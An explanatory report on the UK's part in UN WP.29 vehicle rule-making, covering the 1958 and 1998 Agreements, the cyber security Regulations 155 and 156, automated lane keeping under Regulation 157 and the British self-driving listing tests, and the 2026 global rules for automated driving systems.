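# The UK at the UN vehicle rules forum (WP.29) and the international rules for automated driving

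## How UN vehicle rules are made and who acts for the UK

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations is the part of the United Nations where governments agree technical rules for cars, lorries, buses, motorcycles and their parts. It is usually called WP.29, its number as a working party of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). UNECE is a regional commission, but any UN member state may take part in the forum, and Japan, China and the United States all do. Its rules have long dealt mainly with brakes, lights, tyres and exhaust gases. Since 2020 WP.29 has also adopted rules for cars that drive themselves, and the United Kingdom has helped to write them.

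Many countries enforce such rules through type approval, in which a government approval authority certifies before sale that a vehicle model meets the technical requirements. The manufacturer submits an example of the model to the authority. The authority, or a test house acting for it, checks the example against the rule and checks that the factory can keep producing matching vehicles. From then on, the manufacturer itself certifies that each vehicle is identical to the approved one.

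If every country wrote its own headlamp rule, a manufacturer would have to design, test and pay for approval again in each market. Common rules remove that cost. They also spare each government from writing technical standards alone, which matters most for new technology that few officials understand well.

### The 1958 and 1998 Agreements

Two treaties provide the common rules, and the UK belongs to both. The older one, the 1958 Agreement, produces UN Regulations. Under its current revised text (United Nations, 2016), a country that applies a UN Regulation must accept the approvals of every other country applying it "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking". This mutual recognition means that a manufacturer can get a model approved by the authority in Germany, Japan or Britain, and that approval is valid in every country that applies the Regulation.

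It also means that Britain has to accept other authorities' judgement. If a requirement is vague, a lenient authority abroad can pass a vehicle that a strict one would have failed, and the strict country must still let it in. The treaty does allow a country to decline to apply a Regulation from the start, or to stop applying it after giving a year's notice. A country can also keep its own national rule, as long as it accepts UN approvals as an alternative. If it finds that vehicles on its market break the technical requirements, it can ban their sale until the manufacturer fixes them. The authority that approved them normally has three months to make sure this happens or withdraw the approval.

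The United States, Canada, China and India are not parties to the 1958 Agreement. American law relies on self-certification, in which manufacturers declare that their vehicles comply and no authority approves them beforehand. The United Nations' *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* (1998), or 1998 Agreement, lets countries outside the 1958 Agreement write rules with its parties. Each country then adopts the resulting Global Technical Regulations into its own law and enforces them in its own way.

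| | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Product | UN Regulations | Global Technical Regulations |
| Who certifies a vehicle | The approval authority of a country that applies the Regulation | An authority or the manufacturer, depending on national law |
| What other countries must accept | Approvals to the latest version of any Regulation they apply | Nothing, since the treaty has no mutual recognition |
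| Vote | Four-fifths of those present and voting | Consensus of those present and voting |
| After the vote | Six months for objections, then entry into force for every party that has not opted out | Countries that voted in favour must start their national rule-making process, but may still decide against the text |
| UK joined | 1963 | 2000 |

The United Nations list of parties to the 1958 Agreement has 60 entries. Cambodia has since joined, in February 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects WP.29 papers. The United Nations record for the 1998 Agreement lists 40 parties.

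The UK's voting power differs between the two treaties. Under the 1958 Agreement, the European Union casts the votes of its 27 member states, well over a fifth of the total, which is enough to block a UN Regulation alone. The UK has only one vote, although it can refuse to apply a Regulation that passes. Under the 1998 Agreement, the UK could block a text alone if the government explained its objection in writing within 60 days. Without that explanation, the objection would count as a vote in favour. Because the UK cannot block a UN Regulation alone, it has to exert its influence mostly before the vote, while experts are still debating the draft.

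### From an expert's paper to a rule in force

The drafting process is much the same under both treaties. UNECE's *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2019), a guide for countries thinking of joining, describes it, and the treaty texts set out the rules for the final votes.

1. A participant sends WP.29 a written proposal for new work. A steering committee considers whether it fits the forum's remit. WP.29 then decides whether to put it on the agenda and which of its six specialist working parties should take it. Automated driving goes to GRVA, the working party on automated, autonomous and connected vehicles, which WP.29 formed in 2018 out of its former group on brakes and running gear.
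2. For a difficult or urgent subject, an informal working group of government and industry experts prepares the draft. Members bring papers that propose wording, raise questions or answer one another's papers. Much of the detailed bargaining happens here.
3. The draft goes to GRVA as a formal document. GRVA normally meets twice a year, and it can send a draft back to the informal group several times. It has to weigh the safety benefit, the available technology and the cost.
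4. GRVA recommends the finished text to WP.29, which meets three times a year. Countries outside the treaty concerned can still comment at this stage, as can industry and consumer bodies.
5. If nobody raises a substantive objection, WP.29 passes the text to the committee of the relevant treaty. Only governments that are parties vote there, and at least half of them must be present.
6. For a UN Regulation, the UN Secretary-General notifies all the parties and a six-month clock starts. If more than a fifth of them object, the Regulation falls for everyone. Otherwise it enters into force on the date written into it.

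Amendments to a UN Regulation follow the same process, except that only the countries applying that Regulation vote. A country may also approve a vehicle whose new technology conflicts with an existing Regulation if four-fifths of the voting countries that apply the Regulation authorise it.

Once a UN Regulation enters into force, a country must accept vehicles approved under it. The country decides in its own law whether to make that approval compulsory by banning the sale of new vehicles without it.

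### Who does what for the UK

The Department for Transport (DfT) negotiates for the UK. GRVA's session reports usually credit remarks to "the expert from the United Kingdom" without giving the speaker's employer, but some other records do give it. *Overview of the UN Task Force on Cyber Security and OTA Issues* (Shields, 2017), for example, lists the task force's British co-chair as Darren Handley of DfT.

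The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CCAV), a unit that DfT set up jointly with the government's business department in 2015, handles domestic policy on self-driving vehicles. A UN rule on how an automated car must behave is of little use in Britain until domestic policy settles who may use such a car and on what terms.

The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), an executive agency of DfT, issues the approvals. According to its *UNECE Type Approval* page, the VCA is the designated UK authority for UN Regulations, and all other countries applying a given Regulation accept its approvals, including as part of whole-vehicle approval in Great Britain and the EU. Approvals carry a country number, and the UK's is E11.

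VCA also has to interpret the rules, because it must decide what the text requires before it can approve a vehicle. For a headlamp this may only require a measurement, but assessing a manufacturer's security procedures or a driving system's behaviour in traffic takes considerable judgement, and two authorities can read the same paragraph differently. The 1958 Agreement has a schedule of procedures for settling such disagreements.

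### The UK's early posts

The UK helped lead this work before there were any rules on automated driving to negotiate. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Proposal for Terms of Reference of ITS/Automated Driving Informal Working Group* (2014) reproduces a WP.29 report that lists Japan and the UK as co-chairs of the informal working group on intelligent transport systems. The group met for an hour on the morning of 11 November 2014, mainly to prepare its own terms of reference. WP.29 told the group to start work immediately and to prioritise defining the different levels of automation.

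The group later wrote guidance for regulators on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, WP.29 extended the group's mandate to March 2020 and asked the brakes working party to take on a related item, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). This device records when the automated system was driving, among other things.

Cyber security was an early concern because an intruder could send instructions to a car that accepts them over a network. In March 2017 the British co-chair presented a guideline on cyber security and data protection, and WP.29 adopted it without objection. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Recommendation on Cyber Security* (2018) cover the work from then until a binding Regulation was close, and show that drafting was slow even though almost everyone supported it.

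A task force on cyber security and over-the-air software updates had started work that January. Its job included working out what evidence a manufacturer would need to show for type approval, according to Handley's *Cyber Security and the work of a UNECE task force*. Handley co-chaired the task force with Tetsuya Niikuni of Japan. It brought its recommendations and a draft Regulation to GRVA's first session in September 2018. The American expert pointed out that the text would need changes to suit countries that use self-certification. GRVA asked for a plan to check whether the draft worked in practice.

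At the next session, in early 2019, Japan wanted GRVA to adopt the draft immediately. The European Commission had comments, the motorcycle manufacturers wanted their vehicles left out, and the international federation of motoring clubs objected to the provisions on how long protection should last. GRVA kept the draft open and let the trial go ahead. In June 2019 the British co-chair reported that the manufacturers in the trial accounted for 70 per cent of global sales.

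He also had to defend the draft's design. Manufacturers would have to show that they had a sound system for managing security, but the draft prescribed no technical solutions and did not try to list every risk. The Commission's expert saw that this creates a difficulty under mutual recognition. If one authority audits a company and dozens of countries must accept the result, everyone needs to know what counts as a pass. In September 2019 the Commission's delegation remarked that the experts then working on validation methods for automated driving would face similar problems with audits.

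The task force failed to agree on how long manufacturers should support their vehicles. Germany and Spain, among others, wanted provisions covering a vehicle's whole life, even long after production had stopped. The co-chair told GRVA that because there was no consensus, any existing national rules would apply.

WP.29 adopted the results on 24 June 2020, and both came into force in January 2021, as Inside Global Tech reported. Under UN Regulation No. 155, on cyber security, an authority assesses the manufacturer's management system, which must cover development, production and post-production, before approving the vehicle type. UN Regulation No. 156 applies the same process to software updates and provides for an identification number that links a vehicle's software to the Regulations it affects. The British co-chair had presented that draft to GRVA as well, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Presentation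 on the work of the Task Force on Cybersecurity*. The EU made the cyber security rules mandatory for new vehicle types from July 2022 and for all new vehicles from July 2024, according to a timetable published by Newsfile.

The UN session reports therefore confirm that the UK co-chaired the group behind both Regulations. They are weaker evidence that the UK drafted the text, because a co-chair steers the discussion, reports on it and answers questions, and the reports rarely show which country supplied a given paragraph.

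GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA updates informal group status report to GRVA* (2023) shows that the UK was still co-chair of the group in May 2023. In 2025 and 2026 the UK submitted several proposals under its own name. One of them, from April 2026 and listed by GlobalAutoRegs, concerns the companies that will run fleets of automated vehicles. Regulation No. 155 makes manufacturers manage the risks that come from their suppliers. This requirement doesn't cover fleet operators, because they are customers, even though an attacker who got into an operator's control room might be able to send commands to the cars. The UK proposed that manufacturers should identify such risks and tell operators what minimum security their workstations need.

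In another paper from the same meeting, the UK responded to a German proposal that the authority approving a vehicle should rely only on management-system certificates it had issued itself. Germany proposed this after a case involving two authorities in which enforcement became difficult. The UK replied that the change would cause problems for manufacturers who use several authorities, and suggested leaving the text alone for now while improving the exchange of information between authorities. Draft terms of reference in GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA* (2026) would extend the group's work until November 2029.

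### What WP.29 leaves to others

The 1958 Agreement covers the characteristics of vehicles and their parts. It gives WP.29 no power over traffic law, liability after a crash, or who counts as the driver. An approval under UN Regulation No. 157, the 2020 rule on automated lane keeping, certifies that a car can hold its lane and deal with certain hazards. But each country has to decide in its own law whether the person in the driving seat may read email, and who pays if the car hits something.

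A separate UNECE body, the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety (WP.1), oversees international traffic law, including the 1949 Geneva and 1968 Vienna Conventions on Road Traffic. Article 8 of the Vienna Convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, which poses a problem for self-driving cars. An amendment in force since July 2022, Article 34 bis, treats this requirement as met while a vehicle is using an automated driving system that complies with domestic technical regulations and any applicable international ones, such as WP.29's. The system's use must also comply with domestic law on operation. The UK signed the Vienna Convention in 1968 but ratified it only in March 2018, so it was still a recent party when WP.1 debated amending the treaty for automated driving.

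## Automated lane keeping: UN Regulation 157 and its use in Britain

UN Regulation No. 157 was the first UN rule under which a government could approve a car that does all the driving for part of a journey. It covers the Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS), which steers, accelerates and brakes on motorway-type roads and can prompt the driver to take over. WP.29 adopted the Regulation in June 2020 by 42 votes to none, with one abstention, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The United Nations treaty record shows that the UK has applied it since it came into force on 22 January 2021.

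A car with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance can make many of the same movements as an ALKS, but its driver has to watch the road the whole time, which an ALKS should make unnecessary. The Regulation sets out what the system must do while the driver looks elsewhere, but national law determines whether the driver may look away. Britain began considering that question in August 2020.

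### What the Regulation requires

The original version of *UN Regulation No 157*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union in 2021, applies to passenger cars at up to 60 km/h (37 mph), on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. In practice, this mostly means motorway traffic jams.

The driver must switch the system on deliberately. It will start only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened, the road and weather are suitable, the data recorder works and a self-check finds no fault. It must then keep checking that the driver is able to take over. It must have detected at least two signs of this in the previous 30 seconds, such as blinking or a head movement. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds it must prompt the driver to take back control.

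The Regulation calls this request a transition demand. The system must also issue one when it meets something it can't handle, such as a motorway exit, roadworks or missing lane markings. The car shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel, with a sound or a vibration, and clears any film or email from its built-in screen. Within four seconds the warning must get stronger and include something the driver can feel. The Department for Transport's *Safe Use of Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS)* (2021) says the UK negotiated for a warning at this point that drivers could both hear and feel, and mentions the benefit to drivers with impaired hearing.

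The driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond. A car at 60 km/h covers about 167 metres in that time. If the driver does nothing, the system begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. Under the original version of the regulation, the car switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop in its lane, normally no harder than 4 m/s². From 60 km/h that takes at least four seconds and 35 metres. After a severe failure, the system can start the manoeuvre immediately.

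Drivers need some training to take back control. In its call for evidence, *Safe Use of Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS)* (2020), the Department for Transport pointed out that pressing the brake without holding the steering wheel triggers a transition demand but does not slow the car.

The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". For some hazards the Regulation puts numbers on this. When a slower vehicle cuts in, the formula in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires the ALKS to avoid a collision if

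time to collision > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed between the two vehicles. The first term is the time to collision at which steady braking at 6 m/s² would just prevent an impact, and the second adds a small allowance. With a difference of 30 km/h the threshold is about 1.04 seconds, or a gap of roughly nine metres. The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. For hazards without such numbers, the original text required the system to do at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", a phrase that caused much argument in Britain.

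The data recorder, or DSSAD, logs when the system switches on and off, each transition demand and its cause, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and severe failures. Investigators can use this record to find out whether the human or the system was driving just before a crash. National law governs who may see the data.

To get approval, a manufacturer submits its safety documents for audit and puts the car through track tests. The car has to hold its lane through bends, stop for a stationary road user, follow a braking car, and cope with a vehicle cutting in and with an obstacle that appears when the car ahead changes lane. Its sensors must detect objects at least 46 metres ahead and across the lanes on either side. The car is also tested on real roads, but the manufacturer and its test house choose the country, so an ALKS can pass without having been driven in Britain.

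### Higher speeds and lane changes

A system limited to 60 km/h is of little use when traffic is moving faster than that. In its call for evidence, the Department for Transport considered letting an ALKS run at up to 70 mph in Britain if the manufacturer declared that it could do so safely. Nine of the twelve insurers that replied opposed this. Manufacturers wanted higher speeds but preferred to get them by amending the UN Regulation. A separate limit for Britain would have brought back the differing national standards that UN Regulations are meant to avoid.

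Germany proposed such an amendment in September 2020, before the Regulation was in force, seeking a limit of 130 km/h and permission to change lanes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan, Canada and the United States did not support the proposals. A British expert was already working on rules for changing lane during a minimal risk manoeuvre, so that a car whose driver had not responded could leave a live lane.

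A special interest group under GRVA, with a British co-chair, prepared the new text. The UK submitted a paper on lane changes on 18 January 2022. Japan and the trade bodies for vehicle makers (OICA) and parts suppliers (CLEPA) submitted papers to the same meeting, and the group's leaders offered a compromise on the last day, according to GlobalAutoRegs' list of papers. GRVA then sent a draft to WP.29 but kept the right to review it in May. On 14 February the UK proposed changes to that draft. In May the British expert reported that the group had dealt with the open points, including lane changes above 60 km/h and swerving across a lane marking to avoid a crash, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). Because several parties contributed to the text, it is easier to establish that the UK co-chaired the group than that it wrote any one rule.

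WP.29 adopted the amendment in June 2022, and it came into force on 4 January 2023. It allows speeds of up to 130 km/h, but any system that goes above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre. For an ordinary lane change, the car should not force a vehicle approaching from behind to brake harder than 3 m/s². If its sensors detect nothing behind, it must assume that a vehicle is just beyond their range and approaching at 30 km/h above the speed limit, or at 160 km/h if that is lower. On a British motorway, the assumed speed is about 142 km/h.

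WP.29 has kept the original version of the Regulation alongside the faster one and still amends both. An amendment in force from June 2022 extended the original to lorries and buses, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. In 2025 WP.29 restricted ordinary lane changes under the faster version to roads where the system can "assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle", GlobalAutoRegs reports.

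### Listing and the two British tests

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the Transport Secretary must keep a list of all vehicles that can safely and lawfully drive themselves in Great Britain in at least some circumstances. If a listed vehicle crashes while driving itself, its insurer compensates the victims much as it would after an ordinary crash. A vehicle is "driving itself" when no individual is controlling it or needs to monitor it. Because the Transport Secretary must list any vehicle that qualifies, the argument was about what "control" and "monitor" mean.

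The Department for Transport devised a legal test for each word. A vehicle passes the control test if the person inside controls neither its speed nor its steering. An ALKS does this almost by definition. The monitoring test is much harder. Without a human watching, the vehicle must be able to:

- comply with the relevant traffic rules
- avoid collisions that a competent and careful driver could avoid
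- treat other road users with reasonable consideration
- avoid putting itself where it would cause a collision
- recognise when it is outside its operational design domain, the conditions in which its maker designed it to drive.

DfT's provisional view was that an ALKS could pass, but it raised three concerns. The vehicle might miss a police car signalling from behind, because the original Regulation did not require rear-facing sensors. It might not detect that it had knocked over a motorcyclist filtering between lanes. It might also miss a temporary speed limit on a gantry, because nobody had to test its sensors' upward field of view.

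### What the call for evidence found

The call for evidence drew 186 responses, 104 from individuals and 82 from organisations. The Department for Transport published these percentages in April 2021:

| Question | Yes | No | Don't know | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about automatically treating every approved ALKS car as automated? | 41% | 33% | 10% | 16% |
| Are the monitoring and control tests a reasonable framework? | 40% | 28% | 9% | 23% |
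| Agree with DfT's view of how an ALKS meets them? | 31% | 28% | 17% | 24% |
| Is ten seconds fast enough to respond to police and other enforcement vehicles? | 26% | 44% | 11% | 19% |
| Should drivers be allowed to do other things while an ALKS is on? | 32% | 45% | 6% | 17% |
| Agree with allowing an ALKS at up to 70 mph? | 37% | 41% | 7% | 15% |

The respondents chose to take part, so the figures do not measure public opinion. DfT wrote in its summary that a majority had concerns about treating every approved car as automated, but the figure was 41 per cent, or 49 per cent of those who answered the question.

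Most of those who explained their concerns thought that an ALKS was really a driver assistance system. Some cited a position paper by Thatcham Research (the insurers' research centre) and the Association of British Insurers. Insurers, law firms and road safety groups generally shared these doubts. Respondents worried that the system could not deal with falling debris, and that a driver who had stopped watching could not step in quickly enough. They also thought that stopping in a live lane failed DfT's own requirement that the vehicle should not put itself where it would cause a collision.

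Some respondents thought the ten-second handover was too short, because a distracted driver might need 12 to 20 seconds, or even 30, to understand the traffic and take over safely. Others thought it was too long if a police officer was trying to warn of danger ahead. A longer handover gives the driver more time but delays the response to the officer, so no single figure could satisfy both groups. The only way to meet both concerns is for the system to deal with more situations by itself.

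Manufacturers thought the tests were adequate and reflected the Regulation fairly. But they also wanted drivers to stay aware enough to respond to "extraordinary external conditions", and some suggested that the driver should have a duty of "vigilance". This weakened their case, because if the driver has to look out for unusual events that the system may miss, someone needs to monitor the vehicle, and it falls outside the Act's definition.

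### The "competent and careful driver"

Respondents commented most on the part of the tests that requires a system to avoid collisions that a competent and careful driver could avoid, mainly because this is hard to assess objectively. Some asked DfT to define such a driver, and others wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers. Still others thought the standard was unachievable, or incompatible with obeying every traffic rule. Several pointed out that a system unable to change lanes could not match a good driver, who would try to get a failing car out of the traffic.

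One suggestion was to require only that the vehicle avoid putting itself where it could cause a collision. This would be easier to judge, but it would not require the vehicle to prevent crashes that other people start, even when a good driver would have prevented them. Other respondents preferred to draw on twelve criteria for safe automation that Thatcham had published.

Some organisations complained that the UK should not set such criteria without international discussion. The complaint is weaker for this standard, because DfT took the phrase from Regulation 157, or at least shared it. The Regulation's annex on safety audits also defined unreasonable risk by comparison with a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". The objection has more merit where British officials apply the standard to a car that a foreign authority has already approved, since the two could reach different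 conclusions. But Britain needed some test of its own, because the 2018 Act depends on whether a person must monitor the vehicle and the UN Regulation does not set out what drivers may do.

### The government's reply

In April 2021 the government announced that it expected to list cars with an ALKS. It would list each model separately after whole-vehicle approval, so that the Transport Secretary could first consider any new evidence. The Department for Transport kept all five monitoring criteria and clarified that they apply only while the vehicle is within its operational design domain and can identify the limits of that domain. It concluded that an ALKS could and must deal with police signals, minor collisions and British road signs.

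DfT's answer on stopping in lane was more legal than practical. The department described the manoeuvre as a last resort that would rarely happen unless the driver was incapacitated. It added that once a transition demand runs out, the vehicle no longer counts as driving itself and the driver's responsibilities return. On this reading, a stop in lane does not disqualify the vehicle as self-driving. But this does not protect the driver behind, and it returns responsibility to someone who has not responded to the transition demand.

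DfT also dropped a plan to protect drivers from prosecution when an ALKS stops without good reason and without warning, because its lawyers saw no way under the motorway regulations to exempt the driver without also exempting the vehicle. The department said it would look for a solution with the enforcement authorities.

The UK pursued the question of minor collisions at the UN. The original Regulation required a car to stop after a "detectable collision" but set no standard for detection. GlobalAutoRegs lists British proposals on this term from June and December 2021. Where national traffic rules require a response to a collision, the higher-speed version of the Regulation requires the system to respond to any collision that a competent and careful human driver could be expected to recognise. It also requires the system to respond to emergency and enforcement vehicles. UN rules now explicitly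 cover two of the three gaps that DfT identified in 2020, although a test house still has to judge what a careful driver would have noticed.

### A car approved abroad

Suppose the German approval authority certifies a car under Regulation 157 and the manufacturer wants to offer it in Britain as self-driving.

1. The UK must accept the German approval as proof that the ALKS meets the Regulation. It cannot repeat the track tests or demand a second approval.
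2. The manufacturer applies for whole-vehicle approval in Great Britain. VCA checks that the ALKS approval is valid and covers British roads.
3. VCA then carries out a listing review, which the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes. It checks that the operational design domain includes the UK, and that the documents contain adequate evidence of compliance with British traffic rules and of validation in Great Britain. It also looks for any conflict with VCA's own interpretations of the Regulation. The manufacturer must explain how to download the DSSAD data and how long the car keeps them.
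4. VCA reports to DfT. If neither knows of evidence that casts doubt on the car's ability to drive itself safely and lawfully, the Transport Secretary lists the model. Its keepers must then insure it as an automated vehicle, even if they never use the system.

A manufacturer can also add an ALKS to cars already on the road through a software update. In that case it has to explain how it will get the owner's consent and tell the owner to update the car's registration and insurance.

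If the car fails the review, its German approval remains valid and Britain can't use the review to keep it off the market. But the car does not get self-driving status, so its driver has to keep watching the road. The best argument that the review is compatible with mutual recognition is that the British list settles only the legal position of the person in the driving seat, which the 1958 Agreement leaves to national law. The Vehicle Certification Agency describes its review as "without prejudice" to the UK's obligations under the Agreement.

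However, the review partly overlaps with the approval. Regulation 157 requires compliance with traffic rules in the country of operation, so the German authority should already have considered British rules. If VCA finds the evidence inadequate, it is in effect disagreeing with the approval. The check against VCA's own interpretations is harder still to defend, because the Agreement has a separate procedure for disputes between authorities. A manufacturer that must produce extra British evidence before customers can use the system as intended may also see this as little different from the "further documentation" that the Agreement rules out. The review looks compatible with the Agreement as long as VCA only reads the approval file and decides on the car's status in Britain, but it would be much less so if VCA routinely asked for new tests.

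In early May 2026, the government's page *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022) still showed no vehicles, so there was not yet a listed car to use as a precedent. Ministers had said five years earlier that they expected to list some. It is not clear from the empty list whether manufacturers had failed the review or had never asked for one.

DfT raised the underlying problem at GRVA in February 2021, when it presented a paper on putting the Regulation into practice. GRVA asked whether an approval authority in one country would know enough about another's detailed traffic rules (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2021). In January 2026 Germany proposed restoring the requirement that the approving authority inform each country where the manufacturer planned to use the system before granting approval (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2026). OICA and CLEPA at first opposed mandatory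 advance notice but were willing to share safety documents and a list of the countries covered (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2026).

By July the two trade bodies had put forward their own version, which included advance notice. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the British representative presented the special interest group's changes to that version in September, and GRVA adopted the result. Under the trade bodies' proposal, the manufacturer would explain how it had identified each country's traffic rules and what testing it had done for that country. The approving authority would inform the other countries at least 30 days before granting approval, and they would have 30 days to comment on the authority's interpretation of the Regulation. Any dispute would go through the 1958 Agreement's procedure. VCA could then raise doubts about a German approval before Germany issued it, but could not veto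 it. WP.29 is due to vote on the amendment in March 2027.

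## The 2026 UN regulations on automated driving systems and the UK's part in them

Regulation 157 covers motorway-type roads and requires a driver to be ready to take over. In June 2026 WP.29 adopted two much broader texts. They apply to any automated driving system (ADS), meaning hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis, so they also cover vehicles with no driver. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), they are the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving.

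The two regulations are Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, under the 1998 Agreement, and UN Regulation No. 185, under the 1958 Agreement. They were meant to have the same technical requirements, as Canada's representative told WP.29, according to the minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

### Why there are two texts

Two informal working groups did the preparatory work. FRAV worked on functional requirements, or what an automated vehicle should be able to do, and VMAD worked on how to check that it can. Both groups sent WP.29 draft guidelines in March 2022, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2022). The groups worked outside both treaties, so countries with type approval and countries with self-certification could take part on equal terms.

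In September 2023 the UK and the European Commission proposed a task force to turn this work into a UN Regulation, which would have put it under the 1958 Agreement. GRVA was divided over the proposal, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new Task Force on Automated Driving Systems* (2023). The United States urged GRVA not to start a process that would exclude American, Canadian and Chinese participants, and announced that it would sponsor a GTR. Canada wanted to keep the existing groups, and China suggested writing both a UN Regulation and a GTR. Japan and Germany supported the proposal. The Commission's representative answered that delaying the countries in the 1958 Agreement was "also a form of exclusion".

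In November 2023 WP.29 agreed to develop a UN Regulation and a GTR together by 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory approach for Automated Driving Systems* (2023). A GTR alone would have given British and European manufacturers no mutual recognition, and a UN Regulation written without the United States and China would have had no force in two of the main markets for driverless taxis. The UK, with EU support, asked for a timeline and a way to track progress. A single informal group would write the shared requirements, and a series of GRVA workshops would write the provisions specific to each treaty. The UK and the Commission got a UN Regulation on schedule, but not the separate task force they had wanted.

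Regulation 185 and the GTR differ mainly in who checks the manufacturer's evidence. An approval authority checks it under Regulation 185, and whoever national law provides for checks it under the GTR. In May 2026 the drafters replaced the words "approval authority" with "assessment" in one paragraph of the GTR, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Countries can also add to the GTR. China told GRVA that its national regulation would use the draft but include more detailed provisions.

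Regulation 185 applies to cars, buses, vans and lorries, and to some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

### What a manufacturer has to show

An ADS must be free from unreasonable safety risk and drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This applies in ordinary traffic, in critical situations such as an imminent collision, and when part of the system fails. The ADS must obey the traffic rules within its operational design domain, respond to emergency vehicles and avoid disrupting traffic unreasonably. If it cannot carry on, it falls back to a "mitigated risk condition", for example by stopping.

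The UK has proposed guidance on some of these points, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. Under the proposal, an ADS may join a road from a slip road or wait to make a turn even if other drivers have to slow down, because this is normal in traffic. It must have a way of responding when a police officer uses lights, a siren or a written sign to tell it to pull over or avoid a road. The manufacturer may arrange for someone to intervene remotely, or let the officer drive the vehicle.

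GRVA also discussed whether animals count as road users. An expert from Sentient Futures asked for the definition to include them. The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether including animals would mean an ADS had to respond to insects. The experts postponed the question until July 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026).

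The requirements on users matter most where the system can hand the driving back to a person, called the fallback user. The vehicle has to keep showing the user relevant information, which it could do with dashboard colours or ambient lighting. One provision concerns whether the user is looking at "the driving task relevant area". Draft guidance divides this area into zones such as the windscreen, side windows and mirrors. Under that guidance, whether looking at one zone is enough depends on the situation.

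The manufacturer must have a safety management system, which is a set of audited processes for managing safety from development until long after sale. Regulation 155 takes a similar approach to cyber security. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the authority's checks under the draft guidance include whether the company's safety policy sets out who is responsible for safety and how staff are brought into a "culture of safety".

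Testing combines simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. Simulation can cover rare and dangerous events, but it is only useful if it matches reality, so the manufacturer has to show that its simulation tools are credible and that it understands their limits, as the law firm Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains. Authorities can also run confirmatory tests. The Commission proposed guidance allowing these tests to be virtual and to take the system to or beyond the edge of its operational design domain. It also wanted manufacturers to test with people other than their own engineers.

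All this evidence goes into the safety case, a structured argument that the system is free from unreasonable risk. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car detects cyclists at night, present track and road results as evidence, and argue that these results apply to the streets where the car will operate. If all the tests took place on well-lit roads, an assessor can reject the argument even though the car passed every test.

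The vehicle must also carry a data recorder, the DSSAD. In May 2026 the drafters agreed that images should cover the seven seconds before and after the event that triggers a recording.

Once vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must notify the authorities promptly of critical occurrences, follow up with short-term reports and send periodic reports on wider trends. The authorities can use these reports to check whether the claims in the safety case hold true in traffic.

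### Audits instead of fixed tests

In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the texts rely more on the management system, safety case and reporting than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". Regulation 157 could specify a short list of track tests because an ALKS does a limited job on one kind of road. An ADS may have to deal with junctions, roadworks, cyclists and police officers in any combination, and no list of tests could cover every combination. A manufacturer could also tune its system to pass a published list of tests without making it safer in other situations.

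As with the cyber security rules, an audit's result depends on who carries it out. This drawback matters more here because the authority has to judge how well a vehicle drives. The drafters' main remedy is a guidance and interpretation document, which gives explanations and examples alongside the text of the regulations and creates no new obligations. A draft went to GRVA for its September 2026 session, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

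### The UK as co-chair and contributor

The UK was one of six leaders of the new drafting group, with Canada, China, the European Commission, Japan and the United States, according to WP.29's minutes from March 2024, in GlobalAutoRegs' *Vehicle automation* (2023). The same six had sponsored the proposal for a GTR. The minutes do not name individuals, so they do not show who held the British post. The Department for Transport is named on two 2024 papers about traffic scenarios for testing, and the UK reported on a GRVA workshop on the same subject in London in July 2024.

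The group held 11 hybrid and 24 online meetings in about two years. The lists of papers in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* (2024) and GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* (2025) show that the UK contributed to almost every part of the texts. These are some of its main papers, including earlier ones for FRAV:

| Date | Subject | Submitted with |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Defining the rules of the road | WMG, at the University of Warwick |
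| April 2022 | Two updates on the rules of the road | |
| December 2022 | Definition of "minimal risk condition" | |
| November 2024 | General requirements; types of ADS feature | |
| March 2025 | Draft of the common safety provisions | |
| May 2025 | Safety management system and its audit | |
| June 2025 | Comments on the DSSAD provisions | |
| July to October 2025 | Cyber security and software updates | |
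| October 2025 | Vehicle combinations driven by an ADS | |
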